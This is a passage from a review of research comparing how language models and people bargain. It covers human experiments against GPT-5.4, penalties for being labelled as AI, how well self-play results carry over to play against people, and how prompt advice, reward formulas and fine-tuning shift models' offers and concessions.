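A higher agreement rate can also raise efficiency even if the contracts are worse. Suppose people agree in 80% of negotiations and their contracts earn 95% of the best joint profit, while models always agree and their contracts earn 85%. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, people average 76% and models 85%. Refusals also affect comparisons of how profit is divided. When people refuse lopsided contracts that models accept, those contracts count only in the models' average. Some of the extra inequality between models could therefore come from deals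 that people would never have made.

Models were less efficient when the supplier's cost was private. In another condition, the researchers deceived the supplier's model into believing its costs were higher than they were. This helped the supplier but hurt the retailer and reduced efficiency, presumably because the model set its minimum price too high.

Newer models also agree readily. Liang and Xu report agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations between models. Negotiations in their main set averaged 3.1 rounds, and those in a further set with no penalty for delay averaged 4.1, so models settled quickly even when they had no reason to hurry. In *TERMS-Bench*, where 13 models faced scripted opponents, the leading models closed nearly all the deals they could, but differed in how much surplus they captured.

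### People bargaining against GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 students in Osaka divide 100 points over up to three stages. The first player offers the second player a share of the points. If the second player refuses, they make a counter-offer, which the first player can accept or refuse and then make a final offer. Each refusal reduces the value of the first player's points to 60% of what it was, and the second player's to 40%.

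A second player who cares only about points should accept an opening offer of 16. If bargaining reached the final stage, the first player could offer nothing and keep all 100 points, which would be worth 36 by then. To avoid this, the second player would have to offer 60 in the middle stage, which is also worth 36 to the first player. The second player would keep 40, worth 16 after the delay, so they would gain nothing by refusing an opening offer of 16. Almost everyone in the experiment offered more than 16.

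Each student played ten rounds, with new opponents and roles each time, and received 40 yen per point for one round picked at random. A third of the students played each other, and a third played GPT-5.4, whose prompt contained only the rules, its role and the history of the round. The remaining third also played GPT-5.4, but had an even chance of receiving their own earnings or those of a GPT-5.4 agent that had played the same role against someone else. Points a student left to the model could therefore go to another person.

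People opened with lower offers to the model than to each other, averaging 38.2 points against 41.7. They offered an even split in 27 of 130 rounds with a person but only 9 of 130 with the model. The difference in average offers remained statistically significant when the researchers accounted for each student making several offers. The average offer to the model was almost the same, at 38.3, when a person might benefit.

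That possibility did affect how people responded to offers. When offered less than 50, people accepted 86.0% of the model's offers and 85.3% of another person's, but they accepted 97.6% of the model's offers when its earnings could go to a person. Fu and colleagues suggest that a refusal now risked hurting someone, while first players were already in such a strong position that concern for others barely changed their offers. The rule also halved the chance that a student's own result would count, so students gave up less expected pay by refusing an unfair offer. That should have led to more refusals, so it can't explain why there were fewer. But the students had to work out for themselves that their decisions might affect someone else's pay, and many said afterwards that this hadn't influenced them much.

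### What each side did after a refusal

GPT-5.4's opening offers and acceptance rate were close to people's, but its behaviour after a refusal was very different. The figures below leave out the rounds in which another person might benefit, and the last row includes a count implied by the paper's regressions:

| Measure | People facing people | GPT-5.4 facing people |
|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer | 41.7 | 40.0 |
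| Openings that offered an even split | 27 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
| Offers below 50 that the player accepted | 85.3% | 82.9% |
| Average counter-offer after refusing | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Refused openings that led to no deal | 11 of 15 | 0 of 20 |

When GPT-5.4 refused a person's opening offer, it made a generous counter-offer, and the two always reached a deal in the end. Pairs of people usually ended up with nothing after one refused the other's opening offer.

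People who moved first earned more against the model than against another person, almost entirely because they avoided breakdowns. They averaged 56.3 points against the model and 51.4 against another person, but excluding the 11 failed negotiations between people raises the second average to about 56.1. People offered the model less than they offered each other, but they also lost some points to delay when it refused.

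GPT-5.4's counter-offers are hard to reconcile with its refusals. It offered 58 points and kept 42, which were worth only 16.8 after the delay. In all 20 cases, it had just refused an opening that would have given it more than its own counter-offer did. People did the same in 11 of 15 cases when they faced another person. Economists often interpret such refusals as punishment for unfairness, since the refuser accepts a loss to deny the other side a good deal. This explanation fits GPT-5.4 less well, because the model then offered the other side more than half the points.

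When the model made the opening offer, all 18 refusals by people left them with fewer points than they had turned down, a significantly higher fraction than the 11 of 15 when people played each other. This doesn't show that people were keener to punish the model, because its offers left almost no way to refuse without losing points. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 rounds, and a player who refuses 40 can only match it by demanding all 100 points in the next stage, when they are worth 40, and getting them.

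Experience seems to have changed how people treated the two kinds of opponent. People lowered their opening offers over the ten rounds, and in the last five they were less likely to accept an unfair offer from a person than from the model. Fu and colleagues suggest that people increasingly saw a person's low offer as deliberate but blamed the model less for the same offer.

### What the label alone changes

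Students who faced GPT-5.4 knew it was a model and also saw how it bargained, so their lower offers could be a response to either. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) separated the two by having people make every decision but presenting some of these people to the other players as AI. They analyzed data from 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and they could leave the third with nothing.

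In groups that included both labels, "human" and "AI", players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round than those presented as human (£0.73 against £0.88). In their opening offers, players presented as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players presented as AI were also left out of agreements a little more often, but about 71% of the earnings gap came from smaller payoffs when they were included. The gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds.

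A model could therefore get worse offers than a person even if it bargained in the same way. The size of this penalty may be different in two-player bargaining, though, because a player there has no one else to make a deal with.

Godazgar and colleagues found no clear difference when they told players that the AI was acting on behalf of a human, though their statistical test couldn't quite rule out a small effect. The gap was £0.148 with that description and £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as independent. In the Osaka experiment, the possibility of a human beneficiary didn't raise opening offers either, but it did affect whether people accepted an unfair offer, where a refusal could have cost the beneficiary money. The Osaka experiment also changed who might be paid, whereas Godazgar and colleagues changed only the description.

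People may also concede differently when they think they face an algorithm. In consumer scenarios studied by Shen and Jin (2024), people adjusted their counter-offers less when an algorithm had made the offer. According to Fu and colleagues, this was because people considered the algorithm's prices more accurate and better informed.

### Whether self-play results carry over

In self-play, a model that gives away too much tends to get it back, because the other players are copies that make the same mistake. Suppose three copies play the trading game, and each gives away $1 more than it needs to in each of its three proposals. Each copy gives away an extra $3 but gets $3 back on average. If one of them played with two people who offered only balanced swaps, it would lose $3 and get nothing back. The group's total gain could be the same in both games.

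GPT-4o's generous proposals are easy to accept, so a person who accepts them might be more of a problem for it than one who often refuses. The more likely danger is that people would learn to wait for these proposals. Qian and colleagues also warn that people who recognise such a model may start to bargain more aggressively, but they couldn't test this because they studied people and models in separate groups.

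Refusals matter more for the high agreement rates between models, because a deal needs both sides to accept. In the main Osaka condition against GPT-5.4, 5 of 260 negotiations failed. The paper's counts imply that the person was the second player, who decides on the final offer, in all five, and that every negotiation in which GPT-5.4 had that role ended in a deal. A near-perfect agreement rate in self-play may therefore depend on both players being models.

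Self-play also hides the effect of unequal ability. *Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings* (2025) found disparities between model families and between model sizes. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which weaker sellers lost up to 14% in profit compared with negotiations between equally capable models. A person could be a much stronger or weaker opponent than a copy of the model.

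But models don't always do worse than people. In *Haggling with a bot*, Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers negotiate with model suppliers over wholesale price and quantity. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the results mostly resembled those between people. But when retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the model suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus.

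*Brave new procurement deals* also shows that a model can bargain hard against people. In three experiments, students and professional negotiators played suppliers facing a buyer built on ChatGPT. A competitive version of the buyer got larger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, and finished sooner, but suppliers trusted it less. A model that concedes readily to its own copy may therefore do so partly because of its instructions, and might act differently when a buyer uses it.

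None of these experiments tests the same model against both itself and people in an otherwise identical game. Fu and colleagues had people play each other and the model, but the model never played itself. Kirshner and colleagues compared pairs of models with pairs of people, without pairing models with people. It is therefore unclear how much either study's results would change if the missing pairing were added.

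### When "human-like" and "unlike humans" are both right

Some of the disagreement about whether models bargain like people arises because models differ from one another. In the trading game, GPT-4o matched people's total gains, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model of the same age, fell well short under the same rules.

The effect of a concession also depends on the task. In the house sale, where Shah and colleagues found models settling below the human median, a concession directly changes the price. In the trading game, the same kind of concession can leave the group's total unchanged. In a supply contract, readiness to concede can even look like an advantage, because it prevents negotiations from failing and so raises joint profit.

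Even for a single model in a single game, the choice of measure can also change whether the model appears to bargain like people. GPT-5.4's average opening offer in Osaka was less than two points below people's, but its offers hardly varied, while about a fifth of people's offers to each other were even splits. A company that used GPT-5.4 to simulate human customers in this game would get the average opening offer about right, but it would miss nearly all the variation between customers and greatly underestimate how often a refused offer ends the negotiation.

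## What prompts and training do to offers and concessions

GPT-5.4 received no tactical advice in the Osaka experiment, so advice can't explain why it almost always opened at 40 points. Many other experiments give models such advice, which makes it hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the model or from its instructions.

### Advice in the tournament prompt

Bergemann and colleagues gave all five models in their tournament the same prompt template, with advice to open aggressively, make shrinking concessions, name precise numbers, apply pressure and consider extras such as bundles. They did not repeat the tournament without the advice on openings and concessions, so the size of its effect on either is unknown.

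Differences between the models are more informative because all five received the same advice. That advice can't by itself explain why o3 opened at three times its cost as a seller while the others opened at about twice theirs. But o3 may have followed the advice to be aggressive more literally, in which case the gap could be smaller without it.

Even the opening prices of about twice the seller's cost may be due in large part to the setup. The models could look up an item's highest and lowest past prices, and the simulator set the seller's cost, which was also its limit, at 60% to 90% of the lowest. The price of one hair dryer in the catalogue had ranged from $365.49 to $429.99, so a seller that asked for the highest past price would open at 1.3 to 2.0 times its cost. For second-hand items, the researchers set the lowest price at half the advertised one, so a seller that asked for the advertised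 price would open at 2.2 to 3.3 times its cost. Because the catalogue included both kinds of item, sellers that only copied a price from the listing could open at about twice their cost on average.

The effect of adding advice to a prompt varies. Takenami and colleagues told the seller to open above its target, which raised prices with all four of their models. When Cosentino and colleagues made both sides plan explicit trades, the car deals barely changed, perhaps because the standard prompt already recommended trading.

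In *AgreeMate* (2024), Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally changed the models' personality instead of their tactics. Aggressive agents tended to dominate and get better deals, while passive agents had smoother negotiations with results that favoured the buyer more. But a personality prompt may change the opening offer, the concessions and the tone all at once, so we can't tell from a better deal which of them mattered. When prompted to reason step by step, the models asked more about the product and used the answers to justify their prices.

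Information can also change a pattern without any advice. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, a description of the house and the nearby sales changed GPT-4.1-mini's pattern.

### Training Qwen3 to bargain

Training changes the model itself, so it can show whether a bargaining habit is permanent. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, in two stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargained in the simulator, using the same prompt template, including its strategy advice. The researchers filtered these negotiations and split them into turns, then trained Qwen3 to produce each turn from everything that came before it.

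The second stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. Qwen3 negotiated each scenario eight times against GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller. Training then favoured the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

These are the results against GPT-4.1 on 400 listings where a deal was possible. Each cell gives the figure before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The last column is the product of the first two and approximates the average share, counting a lost deal as zero.

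| Qwen3 model and role | Surplus share | Deal rate | Share over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22% → 41% → 20% | 70% → 86% → 70% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| 8B seller | 33% → 61% → 32% | 80% → 70% → 78% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 14B buyer | 23% → 45% → 22% | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 14B seller | 39% → 58% → 40% | 97% → 49% → 99% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

The paper's text gives the untrained 8B buyer a deal rate of 53.5%, but the 16.3-point increase it reports after imitation fits the 70% in its table.

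Imitation raised the surplus share in every row and lowered the deal rate in all but the first. A model can raise its average share by refusing its worst deals, without getting better prices in the others. That could explain the whole improvement for the 14B seller, which lost about half its deals and gained less overall. In the other three rows, the share rose even with lost deals counted as zero, so Qwen3 must have got better prices.

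The improvement was especially large for cheap items. When the 8B buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth, its share of the surplus against o3-mini rose from 1.8% before training to 31.5% after imitation. Qwen3 had not trained against o3-mini, so what it learned carried over to a new opponent. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that it learned to scale its openings and concessions to an item's value.

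That conclusion is plausible, but the April 2026 version of the paper reports no opening offers or concession rates for the trained models. A buyer could have earned the larger share by opening lower, conceding more slowly or refusing prices it used to accept. The researchers also say that aggressive openings and gradual concessions emerged late in reinforcement learning, but they give no figures for this. The final surplus shares were about the same as before any training.

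### Why reinforcement learning reversed the gains

The reward in the second stage was:

reward = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × successful commands + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

The first two parts measure whether the model writes usable commands for the simulator. Consistency starts at 1 and falls by half if the model accepts a worse deal than one it rejected earlier. It also falls by half if the model proposes something worse for itself than the other side has already offered or, on another reading of the definition, if it retreats from an offer that the other side refused. The surplus share is zero if there is no deal.

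Bergemann and colleagues argue that this reward pushes a model towards closing deals, because a deal can earn some surplus and walking away earns none. This accounts for the higher deal rates but doesn't fully explain the lost gains. The surplus part of the reward is on average roughly the figure in the table's last column, which fell from 35% to 14% for the 8B buyer. If only surplus had counted, training should have kept the tactics the buyer had learned by imitation. The researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its imitation-trained version, which makes its return to the original shares more puzzling.

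The other parts of the reward may have contributed, since together they can be worth up to 1.5 out of 2.5. A buyer that accepts the first tolerable price has little chance to be inconsistent. One that keeps bargaining might reject 55 and later accept 56, which lowers its reward by 0.25, as much as losing a quarter of the surplus would. Negotiations that grew too long for the model to process earned no reward at all. This happened in about 3% of negotiations at first, and less often as the model learned to finish in fewer rounds. Tracking each part of the reward during training would show whether these incentives made the model settle early.

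The reward also did not discourage deals at a loss, because they earned the same zero surplus as walking away. When no profitable deal was possible, the 8B seller sold below its limit to GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the figure after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. The 14B seller never exceeded 0.25%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising such deals, training against several opponents, and teaching a model to respect its limit before rewarding it for surplus.

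*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* did penalise such deals. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer against a seller built on the same model, using 802 products. The buyer earned its share of the surplus for a deal within its budget, zero for no deal, and a negative reward for a deal above its budget. Even proposing a price above its budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1.

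Before training, this buyer opened very close to its budget. Its first offers fell steeply over the first 12 iterations, and it captured more of the surplus. Between iterations 12 and 20, it bid so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. Its results then recovered, which the researchers attribute to better persuasion and more sensible concessions. Less extreme opening bids may also have helped, since its first offers were lowest when deadlocks were common.

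This model's timid openings are therefore not fixed. The result also casts doubt on whether a reward of zero for walking away is enough to make a model concede, because this buyer also got zero for walking away whenever a deal was possible and still learned to open lower. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the size of the model, the opponent and the imitation stage, so their different results can't be attributed to the reward.

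### Giving the buyer a formula

Oh and colleagues tried to improve bargaining without training, by putting their AgoraBench scoring formula, MERIT, in the buyer's prompt:

score = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × product match

Price reduction is expressed as a fraction of the distance from the seller's opening price to its cost. Product match is 1 when there is only one product. The researchers fitted the weights to the choices of survey participants who compared pairs of negotiations between models.

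The prompt tells the buyer to guess the seller's cost, estimate its own score for possible deals and avoid a breakdown in the talks. The buyer works out its score from its own guesses, and nobody tells it how well it is doing, although Oh and colleagues call this feedback.

The table shows the buyer's average profit per negotiation over a single product, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller. Profit is the buyer's budget minus the price, or zero if there is no deal. In the last column, the buyer's bids follow OG-Narrator's rising schedule.

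| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with formula | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.50 | $30.70 | $25.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $14.40 | $24.10 | $6.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.10 | $19.60 | $40.60 |

All three buyers closed at least 99% of negotiations with either prompt, so the formula helped them by lowering prices. It also prevented breakdowns with older models. In the earlier version of the work, Oh and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's deal rate rose by 19.3 percentage points with the formula.

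With the fixed schedule, Claude closed only 67% of negotiations but earned about twice as much as with the formula. It apparently still conceded too much with the formula, which may encourage this. Suppose a buyer has a budget of $500 for a camera that costs the seller $400, and the seller opened at $550. Under the formula, buying at $500 scores 1.40 despite earning no profit, because the buyer gets the product and a reduction from the opening price. Buying at $450 scores 2.20, and no deal scores zero. To maximize its score, a buyer that could have the camera for $500 should therefore hold out for $450 only if its chance of success is above 64%, whereas to maximize profit it should hold out if it has any chance at all.

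The formula may also matter less than the thinking it prompts. In ten negotiations, 26% of the sentences in GPT-4o's private reasoning concerned the seller's costs, profits or next move when it had the formula, compared with 2% when it didn't. Oh and colleagues wrote another prompt that contained no formula but asked the buyer to consider the seller's likely cost, flexibility and reaction. With this prompt, GPT-4o's score for single products rose from 1.120 to 1.636, slightly above the 1.606 it achieved with the formula.

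The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on negotiations that people had preferred in the survey. When several products were available, its deal rate rose from 65.3% to 93.1% and its score from 0.986 to 1.459. With a single product, where price is the main issue, its score hardly changed (1.325 to 1.332). Models wrote all the dialogues and people only chose between them, so the experiment shows the effect of training on human preferences, which may differ from the effect of training on human haggling. Oh and colleagues nonetheless credit human negotiation strategies for the improvement.

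Neither the prompting nor the fine-tuning results include opening offers or concession rates, so the lower prices could come from lower first bids, slower concessions or both.

### Where human-like patterns could come from

Language models may be imitating the haggling in their human-written training text. If so, a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or act as an assistant, should already show the same patterns. The patterns should also be stronger in a familiar setting, such as a used-car sale, than in an abstract game with the same numbers.

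Another possibility is that this further training, known as post-training, makes models agreeable. An agreeable model should concede faster and accept sooner than its base version, whether buying or selling. The Qwen3 buyer that opened near its budget fits this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits less well, because it conceded fastest as a buyer but also lost the most deals. The small OpenAI models in the house sale are a mixed case, because as buyers they opened at the lowest price the seller could accept.

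A researcher could separate imitation from agreeableness by giving a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same half-finished negotiations and comparing their next offers. Continuing a transcript would suit the base model, which might not follow a list of rules. No bargaining experiment of this kind seems to have been published, though one may exist. Bergemann and colleagues report results for "base" models, but they use the term for Qwen3 before their own training.

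Fine-tuning on human transcripts is another way to test for imitation. One copy of a model could be trained on real negotiations, and another on the same negotiations with the prices altered so that people who split the difference moved a third of the way instead of half. If each copy then used the fraction in its training data when bargaining over new goods, that would be evidence that models can learn such a convention from text, though it would not prove that existing models acquired their habits this way.

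Lewis and colleagues (2017) used negotiations between people to train a system that divided up items, according to Oh and colleagues. That work predates today's general-purpose models, and no published study seems to have measured how training on such negotiations changes a modern model's anchoring or concessions.

If prompt advice produces the patterns, they should weaken when the advice is removed and reverse when it is reversed. Bergemann and colleagues' simulator would suit this test. A researcher could separately include or omit the advice on openings, precise numbers and shrinking concessions, then run the same listings with all eight resulting prompts. A pattern that appears without any of the advice must have another source.

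A habit of choosing round numbers could also look like a bargaining convention, since a round number is often a midpoint too. Multiplying every price in a game by 1.37 would help distinguish the two. Limits of 40 and 60 would become 54.8 and 82.2, and a seller that opened at 58 in the original game should open at about 79.5 if it scales its offers to the situation. If it opens at 80 instead, and its other offers also cluster on round numbers, habit is the likelier explanation.

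These explanations can overlap. People often settle on round numbers too, as they did in the house sale, so a model may have learned its numerical habits from human text. The effect of advice can also depend on training. Qwen3 had the same strategy advice in its prompt before and after imitation training, but the 8B model captured more than a third of the surplus in both roles only after it had seen examples of how to use that advice.
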